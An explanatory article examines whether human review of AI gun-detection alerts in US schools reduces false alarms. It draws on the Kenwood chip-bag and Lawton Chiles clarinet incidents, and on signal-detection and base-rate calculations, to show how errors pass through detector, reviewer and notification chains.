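# Human review of automated threat detection: does it remove false alarms or move the error to a person?

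## How do automated detectors and human reviewers work together?

Automated threat detection uses software to scan sensor data, mostly video from ordinary security cameras, for signs of danger such as a drawn gun. Schools, universities, hospitals and some public transit systems in the United States have installed it. The software has mistaken a clarinet for a gun, and in October 2025 it mistook a bag of chips for one at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Because of such mistakes, vendors and school districts have people check alerts before they go to the police. Under this arrangement, called human-in-the-loop review, a person must look at what the software flagged and decide whether to act on it before anything happens.

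The products gained attention after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. The article names Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes as the main suppliers. Walk-through scanners that look for concealed weapons are a separate technology. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well any commercial system works in schools or elsewhere, so most public descriptions of these products come from the companies that sell them.

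### From camera frame to police car

Suppose a camera over a school entrance films a student holding something dark. The video goes to a server, where software called a detector checks each frame. Omnilert announced in early 2024 that one ordinary graphics card could handle 55 high-definition streams at 15 frames a second, which is 825 frames a second, or about 71 million a day. A detector that misjudged one frame in a million would make about 70 errors a day on that card. The number of separate incidents would presumably be lower, since an object mistaken for a weapon, such as an umbrella, stays in view for many frames.

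The detector labels the objects in each frame (a dog, a person, a possible gun) and scores how strongly a suspicious one resembles a firearm. A score above a set threshold raises an alert, meaning one flagged item, which goes to a person before anyone calls the police. Scores are easy to misread. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the students who sued over the Kenwood incident allege the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent. A score of 90 percent means nine guns in ten such alerts only if somebody has checked the detector's scores against what the objects turned out to be, in places where guns are about as rare as they are at that school.

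Human reviewers do not see detections that fall below the software's threshold. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the company's analysts see no live feed and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. These reviewers therefore cannot catch a gun that the detector misses or that the camera does not show. ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions* says the system does not detect concealed or holstered weapons and, as a rule of thumb, that the object should fill at least 0.1 percent of the pixels in the frame. On a standard high-definition picture, that is about 2,000 pixels, or a square roughly 45 pixels on a side. An Omnilert system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville when a student shot another student dead there in January 2025, but the company says the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of any camera connected to the detector.

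When a score clears the threshold, a person, called the reviewer, examines the alert. Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification* describes giving the reviewer a full-frame still, a magnified view of the suspected gun, a short video clip and a map. ZeroEyes supplies the camera's location, the time and an image with a box drawn around the object. The reviewer then confirms or cancels the alert. On Omnilert's system, one tap or click can call the police, lock doors and sound alarms, so the reviewer may confirm an alert and order a dispatch (sending police or starting a lockdown in response to the alert) in a single action. ZeroEyes advertises three to five seconds for the whole sequence, and Omnilert advertises as little as three seconds for the check plus two for the response.

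Besides confirming or cancelling an alert, a reviewer may be able to notify the school without calling the police. ZeroEyes (2026) describes an alert at High Tech High, a group of charter schools in California, that turned out to be a student with a plastic water gun. The company told school officials because the school bans such toys, and according to the company, the case did not escalate to the police. Misidentifying an object can do much less harm when the reviewer has this option than when they must either call the police or drop the matter.

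Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring in Baltimore County filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged, Matthews reports. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. At those rates, 1,000 flagged objects would produce 40 alerts for the district and less than one call to the police. People may not have done all of this filtering, because "monitoring" could include further software as well as staff. The police-call figure also doesn't measure how many alerts showed a gun, because some alerts involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look.

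### Who decides, and who only hears about it

ZeroEyes says analysts at its own operations center, who are military veterans and former police officers, check every alert before the company notifies the school, the local 911 center and the police. It says it tunes the software to detect first and to avoid false alarms second, because the analysts will filter those out. The school doesn't have to deal with the false alarms that the analysts catch, but it also can't count them, or learn that an analyst dismissed a real gun, unless ZeroEyes chooses to share its logs. Analysts working remotely will also not know local details that could explain an alert, such as when the drama club rehearses.

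In Baltimore County, the customer, the school district, makes the formal decision on each alert. By its own count, the district uses Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes a single check, in which trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate or cancel an alert and notify the county police only if they validate it. These staff can phone the building and may recognize the student. But in a statement to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, an Omnilert spokesperson said the company's own personnel had "verified and forwarded" the Kenwood image to the district's safety team within seconds. According to Matthews, the county also budgets $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service. Baltimore County therefore had two human checks, and the district's public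 explanation left out the first.

Omnilert lets customers choose whether its own centers, a third-party monitoring company or their own designated staff review alerts. It will also deliver alerts to a customer's security center "verified or unverified". The "human in the loop" can therefore be a professional operator at one site and an assistant principal with a phone at another.

In a third arrangement, many people receive the notice at once and most are not expected to act. Baltimore County combined this with its two checks. Administrators outside the safety department receive both alerts and cancellations, which the district says is "for awareness purposes." Fifteen people got the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to inspector general's findings reported by The Baltimore Banner. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*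 reports that the students allege in their lawsuit that the district had configured the system to notify administrators and police once Omnilert's team approved an alert. If so, the picture reached all fifteen before the district's own reviewers had ruled on it.

Whether review comes before notification matters more than the number of recipients. ZeroEyes also notifies several parties, but only after its analysts have decided. When alerts go out before review, a recipient may see the image of an apparent gun but not the later cancellation. The district's rule that these recipients are only to be informed does not stop them from calling an officer, as Kenwood's principal did after the safety staff had cancelled the alert. In effect, each recipient who can contact the police is another reviewer, who can prompt a dispatch but cannot prevent one by dismissing the alert. The inspector general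 recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm occurs when the detector or the reviewer treats a harmless scene as a threat. A miss occurs when the detector fails to flag a real threat or the reviewer cancels the alert. Since both can make either error, a figure for "false alarms" means little unless readers know whether the detector or the reviewer made them.

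An example helps explain the remaining terms. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts, each with a short clip, and a reviewer checks them all. Twenty clips show a gun and 80 show something harmless. Any school should expect a far smaller share of guns than this.

| | Reviewer confirms | Reviewer cancels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun in the clip | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No gun in the clip | 8 | 72 | 80 |
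| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that are real threats. It is 20 percent among these clips but would be tiny among all the scenes the cameras filmed. Precision is the share of alerts, or of dispatches, that turn out to be real. Review raises it from 20 in 100 alerts to 16 in 24 dispatches, or two thirds, if every confirmed alert leads to a dispatch.

Precision depends on what counts as a correct detection. ZeroEyes claims over 1,000 verified dispatches of "actual weapons" in its Frequently Asked Questions, while its spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". Both statements may be true, but a school could not work out from either how often police would respond to a toy.

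Two further rates describe the reviewer. The hit rate is the share of gun clips that the reviewer confirms, 16 of 20, or 0.8. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless clips that the reviewer confirms, 8 of 80, or 0.1. (This is not one minus precision. The reviewer is wrong about a tenth of the harmless clips, but a third of the dispatches are mistaken.) Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, turns the two rates into a measure of how well the reviewer can tell guns from other things, called sensitivity or d′, and a measure of how much evidence the reviewer demands before saying "gun", called the criterion or c:

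d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center, that has a given proportion of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the center, so z(0.5) is 0. For the reviewer in the table, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

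The formulas assume that each clip gives the reviewer some impression of how gun-like the object is, and that this impression varies from clip to clip. Impressions of harmless clips form one bell curve, and impressions of gun clips form another, centered higher on the scale. Sensitivity is the distance between the two centers; when it is zero, the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the point at which the reviewer starts to say "gun", measured from midway between the centers. A positive c means the reviewer leans toward cancelling, and a negative c means the reviewer leans toward confirming. The model also assumes that both curves have the same spread, which is not always true of real data.

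If a colleague reviews the same 100 clips and confirms 18 of the 20 guns and 16 of the 80 harmless objects, the colleague catches more guns but sends out twice as many false alarms, and precision falls to 53 percent. d′ is still 2.12, while c falls from 0.22 to −0.22. The two reviewers distinguish guns from harmless objects equally well, but the colleague needs less certainty to confirm a gun. A vendor could therefore report that its staff had halved their false alarms without showing that they had become better at recognizing guns.

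The detector's threshold works like a person's criterion. Lowering it makes the software flag more guns, but also more harmless objects such as umbrellas. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that its system sends people anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That describes a low threshold, which is more tolerable if a reviewer can cancel alerts.

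### What review can do to an error

The best thing a reviewer can do with a detector's false alarm is remove it. In 72 cases in the table, a reviewer saw that the software was wrong, and no officer left the station.

Across a set of clips, review can also replace false alarms with missed guns. Of the two reviewers compared earlier, the stricter one cancels eight more false alarms than the other, but also two more alerts that the detector had correctly raised for real guns. Anyone who counts only false alarms will record an improvement. The new misses are hard to find, particularly where the vendor reviews alerts before the school hears of them and nobody else sees the cancelled ones.

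The reviewer can also approve the error and pass it on, as happens to eight harmless clips in the table. The reviewer received a score from the detector, but the next person receives an alert that a trained human has verified. Omnilert's monitoring staff passed on the Kenwood image as verified, before the district's reviewers removed the error. Clarence Okoh, an attorney at the nonprofit TechTonic Justice, told Undark that legally these systems are "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines." A report of a possible weapon gives an officer a reason to search. If a software flag alone can provide that reason, a former police officer's confirmation presumably strengthens it.

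## What happened when people reviewed gun alerts in schools?

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, then 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a ride home from football practice. He had an empty Doritos bag in his pocket. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the time of dispatch, which comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported by IBTimes UK.

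| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

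The three officials were the district's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police, whom the students' lawyers identify as a sergeant. They made the right decision in two minutes at most. This means a member of the police department helped cancel the alert about 17 minutes before the department's officers reached the school. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was also notified of the cancellation, and ten of those fifteen people worked for the police.

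The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later investigated, and The Banner reported its findings. Investigators thought that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message." The principal told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact the safety staff and spoken with the police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

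The principal's letter to parents, printed in WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'*, mentions the cancellation before her call to the resource officer, so a parent could easily conclude that she had knowingly reported a cancelled alert. The district's spokesperson said she had not known about the cancellation, and at first added that calling the officer was the correct protocol. Three days after the incident, the spokesperson corrected this and said administrators should work directly with the central security office, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The principal's mistake is not so surprising, given that the district's own spokesperson got the rule wrong that week.

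By the time the first officer arrived, he was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon." That description left out the software that had raised the suspicion and the three people who had dismissed it. The timing may also have made things worse, since during the school day a resource officer in the building might have walked over to the picnic tables to look.

Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports the students' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News describes four detentions but only one search. The students said one officer remarked afterwards, "It's the Omnilert," so at least one officer knew by then where the report had come from. The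 police department said its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. That may be true, in which case the fault arose before the information reached them.

An Omnilert spokesperson said the company's monitoring staff had verified the image as a gun because of the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and that even in hindsight "it still looks like to most people like one." Allen, who saw the picture when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves. The district's reviewers recognized the error almost at once, though they may have relied on the short video that came with the still.

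### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's office opened its inquiry after several complaints, some that the system was ineffective and others that its algorithm singled out disadvantaged students and students of color. In a November 2025 report, investigators concluded that the software had shown no bias at Kenwood. They wrote that it does not consider race or gender and that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near hip or pocket level.

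This finding does not rule out racial disparities, because software that takes no account of race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, for example if it handles dark skin poorly in bad light. Checking for this would require comparing false-alarm rates across groups, and neither The Banner nor WMAR-2 News mentions such a comparison in its account of the report. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which a finding about the software does not settle.

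The district told investigators that principals and assistant principals had attended in-person training sessions before Omnilert went live. Investigators could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. They found only a few meetings about the alert system and no individual training, so it is hard to say whether the principal forgot the rule about calling the security office or never learned it.

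Investigators also pointed out that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. After the students sued, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled," but its software can enforce this only among people who act through it.

The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. The inspector general also recommended that executive staff and county police train on the protocol twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. If the app shows the cancellation on the same screen as the picture, it would help a principal who had overlooked a text, but it would do less for one who saw the cancellation and doubted it.

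### The students' lawsuit

Which of these happened at Kenwood is now in dispute. On 17 November 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the district's head of school safety and several police officers in Baltimore County Circuit Court. They allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on their allegations.

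According to the inspector general, the principal missed the message cancelling the alert. WMAR-2 News reports that the students say she "overrode" the cancellation, and that their lawyer, Lon Engel, questions whether she had the authority to do so. The students allege that more than ten minutes after the cancellation, she opened the original alert, took a screenshot of Allen holding the bag and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. If so, the picture left Omnilert's system as a plain image file, which the software could not mark as cancelled.

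The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture and did not examine it before drawing their guns. Examining it would have given a person another chance to catch the error. Engel asks why none of the ten police employees who had received the alert and its cancellation told the officers on their way to the school that it had been canceled.

The lawsuit also quotes text messages in which the resource officer allegedly told the principal after the search that it had been a "bag of chips not a gun," with a laughing emoji, and she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking." Press coverage has mostly treated the exchange as evidence of callousness. If the exchange is authentic, "thanks for checking" also suggests that she saw the police visit as a way to verify the picture, which three officials had already done from their screens at no risk to the students.

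### Lawton Chiles Middle School, 9 December 2025

Seven weeks later, in Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes' analysts mistakenly confirmed an alert from Lawton Chiles Middle School. The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon held "in the position of a shouldered rifle," according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The school went into lockdown, and police arrived within minutes. An officer searched the classrooms and found no gunman or sign of a disturbance. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, he found a boy with a clarinet who was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day.

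According to the police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, the boy was also wearing a tactical vest. The school's message to families mentioned only a student "holding a musical instrument as if it were a weapon." One parent, Kylee Ciullo, complained that the district had left out the costume and so let people joke about a system she thought had done its job. "It wasn't a child in street clothes," she said. The boy told the officer he had not realized how he was holding the clarinet. The principal nevertheless asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

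"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," said Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, who argued that it was better to send the police than not to. The superintendent said the safety system had worked as intended. Alaimo added that school officials and police chiefs want the company to pass on an alert if it has "a fraction of a doubt."

Alaimo is defending a lenient criterion, which is reasonable for anyone who thinks a missed gunman is far worse than a needless lockdown. But the defence doesn't address sensitivity. An analyst who was better at telling rifles from clarinets could have cancelled this alert without becoming less willing to report a real gun.

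Whether an analyst could have caught the mistake depends on what the picture showed, and the two news accounts differ on how the mistake was discovered. The Post reports that dispatchers cited a closer review of the image ZeroEyes had sent, while WKMG News 6 says the correction came from a further review of the school's security cameras. If the flagged image was enough to reveal an instrument, the analysts misread it. If other footage was needed, they may have judged well with what they had, and the remedy would be to give them more to look at.

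Chad Marlow, a senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the Post that when a computer reports a gun to an evaluator and seconds may be critical, "that person is going to err on the side of saying ..." This is plausible, but the clarinet incident is weak evidence for it. Even without the alert, a person might have mistaken someone in camouflage and a tactical vest, aiming a long dark object down a hallway, for a gunman. To find out whether the alert made the difference, researchers would have to show the same pictures to people with and without the computer's verdict.

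Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network disputed the idea that an unnecessary dispatch is the safe choice. She said that false reports can wear down responders and that they send armed officers into a school expecting to find a shooter. David Riedman, who founded the K-12 School Shooting Database, called the products "unproven technologies" sold on a promise of certainty. ZeroEyes employed Riedman briefly in 2023 and terminated him.

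At both Kenwood and Lawton Chiles, software mistook a student's belongings for a gun and the police came, but the review process failed in different ways. The people with the authority to decide at Kenwood made the correct decision, but it did not reach the principal or the officers in time. At Lawton Chiles, the analysts made the wrong decision, which reached everyone promptly. Restricting who receives alerts would probably have prevented the police response at Kenwood, but it would have made no difference at Lawton Chiles, where the analysts sent the alert on themselves. More accurate analysts might have prevented the lockdown at Lawton Chiles. At Kenwood, they would have improved only Omnilert's review, because the district's own reviewers had already seen that there was no gun.

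In Florida, nobody worked out that the rifle was probably an instrument until after the officer was sent, but he learned this while he was still searching. At Kenwood, the officers set out without having seen that the alert had been cancelled a quarter of an hour earlier.

### Parkville, Clute and Hempfield

Other incidents are less well documented. Baltimore County had a second Omnilert false alarm in November 2025, at Parkville High School, according to Hoodline (2025), which relied on reports by the television station WBAL. It happened at about 5 p.m., again after classes. It is unclear whether the district's safety staff confirmed the alert, as at Lawton Chiles, or somebody acted without them, as at Kenwood.

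In 2023 a high school in Clute, Texas, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person carrying a rifle. The Post's one-sentence mention of the case doesn't say what the supposed rifle was. If ZeroEyes' analysts were already checking every alert, one of them presumably confirmed this false alarm, as happened later at Lawton Chiles.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off its weapons detector in November 2026, and news coverage compared it with Kenwood, though the technology was quite different. Hempfield's detector, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, uses no cameras. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the detector had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders,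 metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, but the superintendent said it was "not near 95%."

CurvePoint's chief executive described Hempfield as a test site and said the company was not supporting any operational use. The district will get its money back.

According to TechSpot, the system can alert staff by text, email or dashboard, and the article doesn't mention anyone reviewing the alerts first. It's hard to see how a reviewer could judge one from the alert alone. A reviewer of camera alerts can recognize a clarinet in the picture, but a disturbance in a radio signal provides no picture to check. Staff would have to stop the student and open the bag, so every false alarm would lead to a search. Hempfield therefore shows how poor an unfiltered detector can be, but it isn't evidence of how well people correct a detector's errors.

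### How often do these systems get it right?

These incidents came to light because something went visibly wrong, so we can't tell from them how often review fails. That requires totals, and the most useful public ones come from Baltimore County. The inspector general reported thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, with police needed for fewer than 1 percent. Engel puts the county's false positives at 12 a day. If he means alerts that reach the district, that would be about 8,800 over two years, which is consistent with the inspector general's total. With 7,000 cameras in the district, each would produce a false alarm only about once every 19 months, or less often if the inspector general's count of 9,500 cameras is right. Even at that low rate per camera, the security office would be interrupted a dozen times a day.

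Several accounts have since treated the 1 percent figure as evidence that the remaining alerts were false positives. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the students' lawsuit cites the inspector general as finding that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* also attributes a 99 percent figure to the inspector general. But that reading counts every replica gun among those alerts as a false positive. The 1 percent figure also doesn't measure how often police responded, since they came to Kenwood even though its alert did not require them.

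Charles County, also in Maryland, shows that a district's false-positive rate depends on what it counts as a false positive. Its schools have used Omnilert since 2023, and their safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that the district had had no false positives. He also said that in most cases he can send a principal pictures of the students who were flagged, ask who they are and contact the parents if, for example, they were playing with toy weapons. Evidently he doesn't count a toy gun as a false positive. Under the reading in the students' lawsuit, every alert he settled that way would be a false positive. A district could therefore report a false-positive rate of zero while its critics, using the same records, reported 99 percent.

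Successes are just as hard to assess. Baltimore County officials showed Councilman Julian Jones examples in which, he said, Omnilert had helped to prevent bad outcomes, but their joint statement with him describes none of them. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) cites a district where a detector identified six real firearms. The count alone doesn't show how reliable the alerts were, because six guns among 20 alerts would be an impressive record, while six among 6,000 would look much like Baltimore County's.

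ZeroEyes' figure has the same problem on a larger scale. The company claims over 1,000 verified dispatches for "actual weapons". The Post received a slightly different version of the claim, that the product, in use in 48 states, had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That is roughly one a day. Judging the analysts also requires the total number of dispatches. If 1,000 dispatches involved weapons, precision would be 91 percent out of a total of 1,100 but 20 percent out of 5,000. The claim doesn't include that total, the number of alerts that analysts cancelled, or the number of guns they missed.

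Without these figures, schools have little information beyond the vendors' descriptions. The New Republic quotes Omnilert's claim that its system can tell guns from "cell phones, hand tools, common office objects and more." ZeroEyes makes its claim about its human analysts. Its web page on the center where they work exists in two versions that differ in only a few phrases. ZeroEyes states in one that "Human verification ensures zero false positives" and in the other that it "minimizes false positives." Neither version is dated, so it is unclear whether the company weakened or strengthened its claim.

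On an ordinary reading, the clarinet incident disproves "zero false positives," because a person verified the alert and there was no gun. ZeroEyes could keep the claim only by holding, as Alaimo did, that sending the police to Lawton Chiles was not an error. "False positive" would then mean a dispatch the company regrets, and a school could not use the claim to predict how often officers will arrive and find no gun. "Minimizes" is easier to defend, but the page gives no number, so the word would apply to almost any reviewer who cancels some of the software's mistakes.

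## How much can a second check reduce false alarms?

The effect of a second check depends on the share of alerts that show a real gun, the share of those that the reviewer confirms, and the share of harmless alerts that the reviewer confirms by mistake. Schools seldom have these numbers, but anyone can calculate the effect for different assumed values.

### Multiplying the two stages

Police go to a real threat only if the detector flags it and the reviewer then confirms it. If the detector flags 90 percent of guns and the reviewer confirms 95 percent of the guns among the alerts, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. False alarms multiply in the same way. With h for a hit rate, f for a false-alarm rate, 1 for the detector and 2 for the reviewer:

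combined hit rate = h₁ × h₂

combined false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

The reviewer's rates have to be measured on the alerts that the detector raises. A general test of spotting guns isn't a substitute, because the detector has already discarded the easy cases, such as empty hallways, and the harmless scenes that remain are the ones where something looks like a gun. *Agentic Security* (2026), on AI tools that probe computer systems for weaknesses, derives the same products by assuming that the two checks err independently. Measuring the reviewer on the detector's alerts makes that assumption unnecessary, because the reviewer's rates then include any errors the two share.

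Neither rate can exceed 1, so a second stage can lower the combined rates but not raise them. Review therefore could not have helped at Antioch High School, where the detector raised no alert.

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, of which 2 show real guns and 998 show harmless objects. A very good reviewer confirms 95 percent of the guns and 2 percent of the harmless objects. A weak reviewer confirms 67 percent of the guns and 21 percent of the harmless objects. The weak reviewer's rates come from a different task and serve only as an illustration. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) recorded them in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, when untrained volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same person.

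| Of 1,000 alerts | No review | Very good reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real guns leading to dispatch | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| False alarms leading to dispatch | 998 | about 20 | about 210 |
| Precision | 0.2% | about 9% | about 0.6% |

(The fractions are averages. Over 10,000 alerts, the very good reviewer would confirm about 19 guns out of 20.)

The very good reviewer cancels 98 percent of the false alarms, yet police still find no gun on about ten of every eleven dispatches. The weak reviewer triples precision but still sends police to about 156 harmless scenes for each real gun, and cancels one in three alerts for real guns.

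Before review, the odds that an alert shows a real gun are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. A reviewer's confirmation multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, h₂/f₂, which is 47.5 for the very good reviewer and about 3.2 for the weak one. Confirmation by the very good reviewer improves the odds greatly, but only to about 1 to 10.5.

ZeroEyes describes its expert review as "eliminating false positives." In this example, for half the dispatches to be real, a reviewer who confirms 95 percent of guns could wrongly confirm at most one in about 525 harmless alerts. For 99 percent to be real, the limit would be one in about 52,000. Guns may make up a larger share of the alerts that ZeroEyes' analysts see, which would make their job easier, but the company would have to publish that share for anyone to know.

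The proportion of alerts that reviewers cancel doesn't measure how well they distinguish real threats from false alarms. Omnilert's monitoring in Baltimore County filtered out 96 percent of alerts. If 2 of 1,000 alerts were for real guns, a reviewer who cancelled 96 percent at random would match that rate and would usually cancel both of the real alerts.

### Why test results don't carry over to live cameras

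A detector that does very well in tests can still produce alerts that are 99.8 percent false where weapons are rare. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, trained a detector for guns, knives and blunt weapons and tested it on 2,191 new pictures. It found 90.2 percent of the weapons with a precision of 94.3 percent. But only 444 of the pictures had no weapon in them, so about four in five had one, a far higher share than in any school hallway.

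Precision depends on the base rate, p, as well as on the detector:

precision = p × h₁ / [p × h₁ + (1 − p) × f₁]

A rough calculation shows how far precision falls when weapons are rare. It treats each test picture as a single case, although Dumitru and Spînu counted detections within pictures. On that basis, the detector flagged about 1,576 of the 1,747 weapon pictures, and its precision of 94.3 percent implies about 95 false alarms. If all of those came from the 444 harmless pictures, the false-alarm rate was about 21 percent. At that rate, the detector would raise more than 2,100 false alarms in 10,000 scenes if only one contained a weapon, and its precision would be about 0.04 percent.

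The detector would probably do better than that in practice. Some of the 95 errors may have been in pictures that did contain a weapon, and the harmless pictures included phones and wallets, which are easier to mistake for weapons than most of what a camera films. The full system also requires a higher score and agreement across several frames before it raises an alert. But even a detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless scene in 1,000 would have a precision of just 8 percent on those 10,000 scenes. If one scene in about 450,000 contained a gun, that detector would match the worked example, with 2 guns in every 1,000 alerts.

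Guns may well be that rare on live cameras. ZeroEyes says its software analyzes over 36,000 images a second, or about 3.1 billion a day. The company's totals work out to roughly one confirmed gun a day. Even if each gun stayed in view for 10,000 images, only about one image in 300,000 would show a confirmed gun.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the same loss of precision in financial data. Their detector treated sudden moves in stock-index futures as signs of an official economic announcement, and they could check every detection against public records of when announcements happened. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, no detections were false. On first Fridays of the month, 82 percent of which had one, 9 percent of detections were false. On a run of business days each month, about 10 percent of which had one, 81.7 percent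 were false.

The average precision on the first two sets of dates was about 95 percent, but precision on the third was 18 percent. The Federal Reserve dates could not reveal a false-alarm problem, because a detector that flagged every date would also have scored 100 percent. Huang and colleagues argue that hit and false-alarm rates carry over to new settings when precision does not. The formula above predicted the third result closely, but they used each set's own hit rate, which ranged from about two thirds to nine tenths. A school would similarly need rates measured on its own cameras, with the umbrellas and band instruments found there.

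Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that even if a warning system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false because collisions are rare.

Walk-through scanners in Baltimore's city high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert on roughly 30 percent, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or some 750,000 over a 180-day school year, and the school system said the scanners had detected no weapons in the previous year. The scanners may have missed some, but even catching every weapon would have made little difference to precision.

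### When the reviewer makes the detector's mistakes

A vendor can also cut false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, which takes no staff time. A fair test of a reviewer is therefore whether they miss fewer guns than a higher threshold would, for the same number of false dispatches.

The bell-curve model of signal detection allows a rough comparison. A detector that flags 90 percent of guns and one harmless scene in 1,000 has a d′ of about 4.4. Holding d′ at that value and raising the threshold until the detector alone produces as few false alarms as each reviewer gives these results:

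| | False dispatches | Real guns leading to dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Very good reviewer | 20 | 1.9 |
| Higher threshold, no reviewer | 20 | 1.3 |
| Weak reviewer | 210 | 1.3 |
| Higher threshold, no reviewer | 210 | 1.8 |

The very good reviewer does much better than the higher threshold. The weak reviewer does worse, so the vendor would be better off dropping that review and raising the threshold instead. The exact figures assume that the scores follow bell curves far into the tails, which is a strong assumption for a real detector, but a vendor could run the same comparison on its own recorded scores.

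The very good reviewer's advantage has to come from evidence the detector didn't use. A reviewer who judged only how much an outline looked like a gun would in effect be applying a stricter threshold to the same score, and could at best match the detector's 1.3 guns. At Kenwood, the features that misled Omnilert's monitoring staff had presumably triggered the software too, but the district's reviewers may have found independent evidence in the video clip.

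Even occasional shared errors sharply increase false dispatches. Suppose the very good reviewer is misled by the same resemblance as the software in one out of ten false alarms and judges the rest as before. False dispatches rise from 20 to about 118, and precision drops from about 9 percent to 1.6 percent. In the model in *Agentic Security*, a second check becomes less useful as it repeats more of the first check's errors, and useless if it repeats them all. *Agentic Security* describes two prompts to the same AI model as "one detector with extra latency."

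Dumitru and Spînu's system does a second check of this kind by comparing successive frames before it accepts a detection. For fire and smoke, this cut false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, but it also made the system miss one of the 24 real fires. Combining readings from many frames helped less with license plates. It raised the number of correctly read plates from 22 to 27 out of 33, but the software misread most of the others in almost every frame, so further frames only repeated the mistake. Comparing frames would probably not clear an umbrella mistaken for a rifle either, because the umbrella would still resemble one in the next frame.

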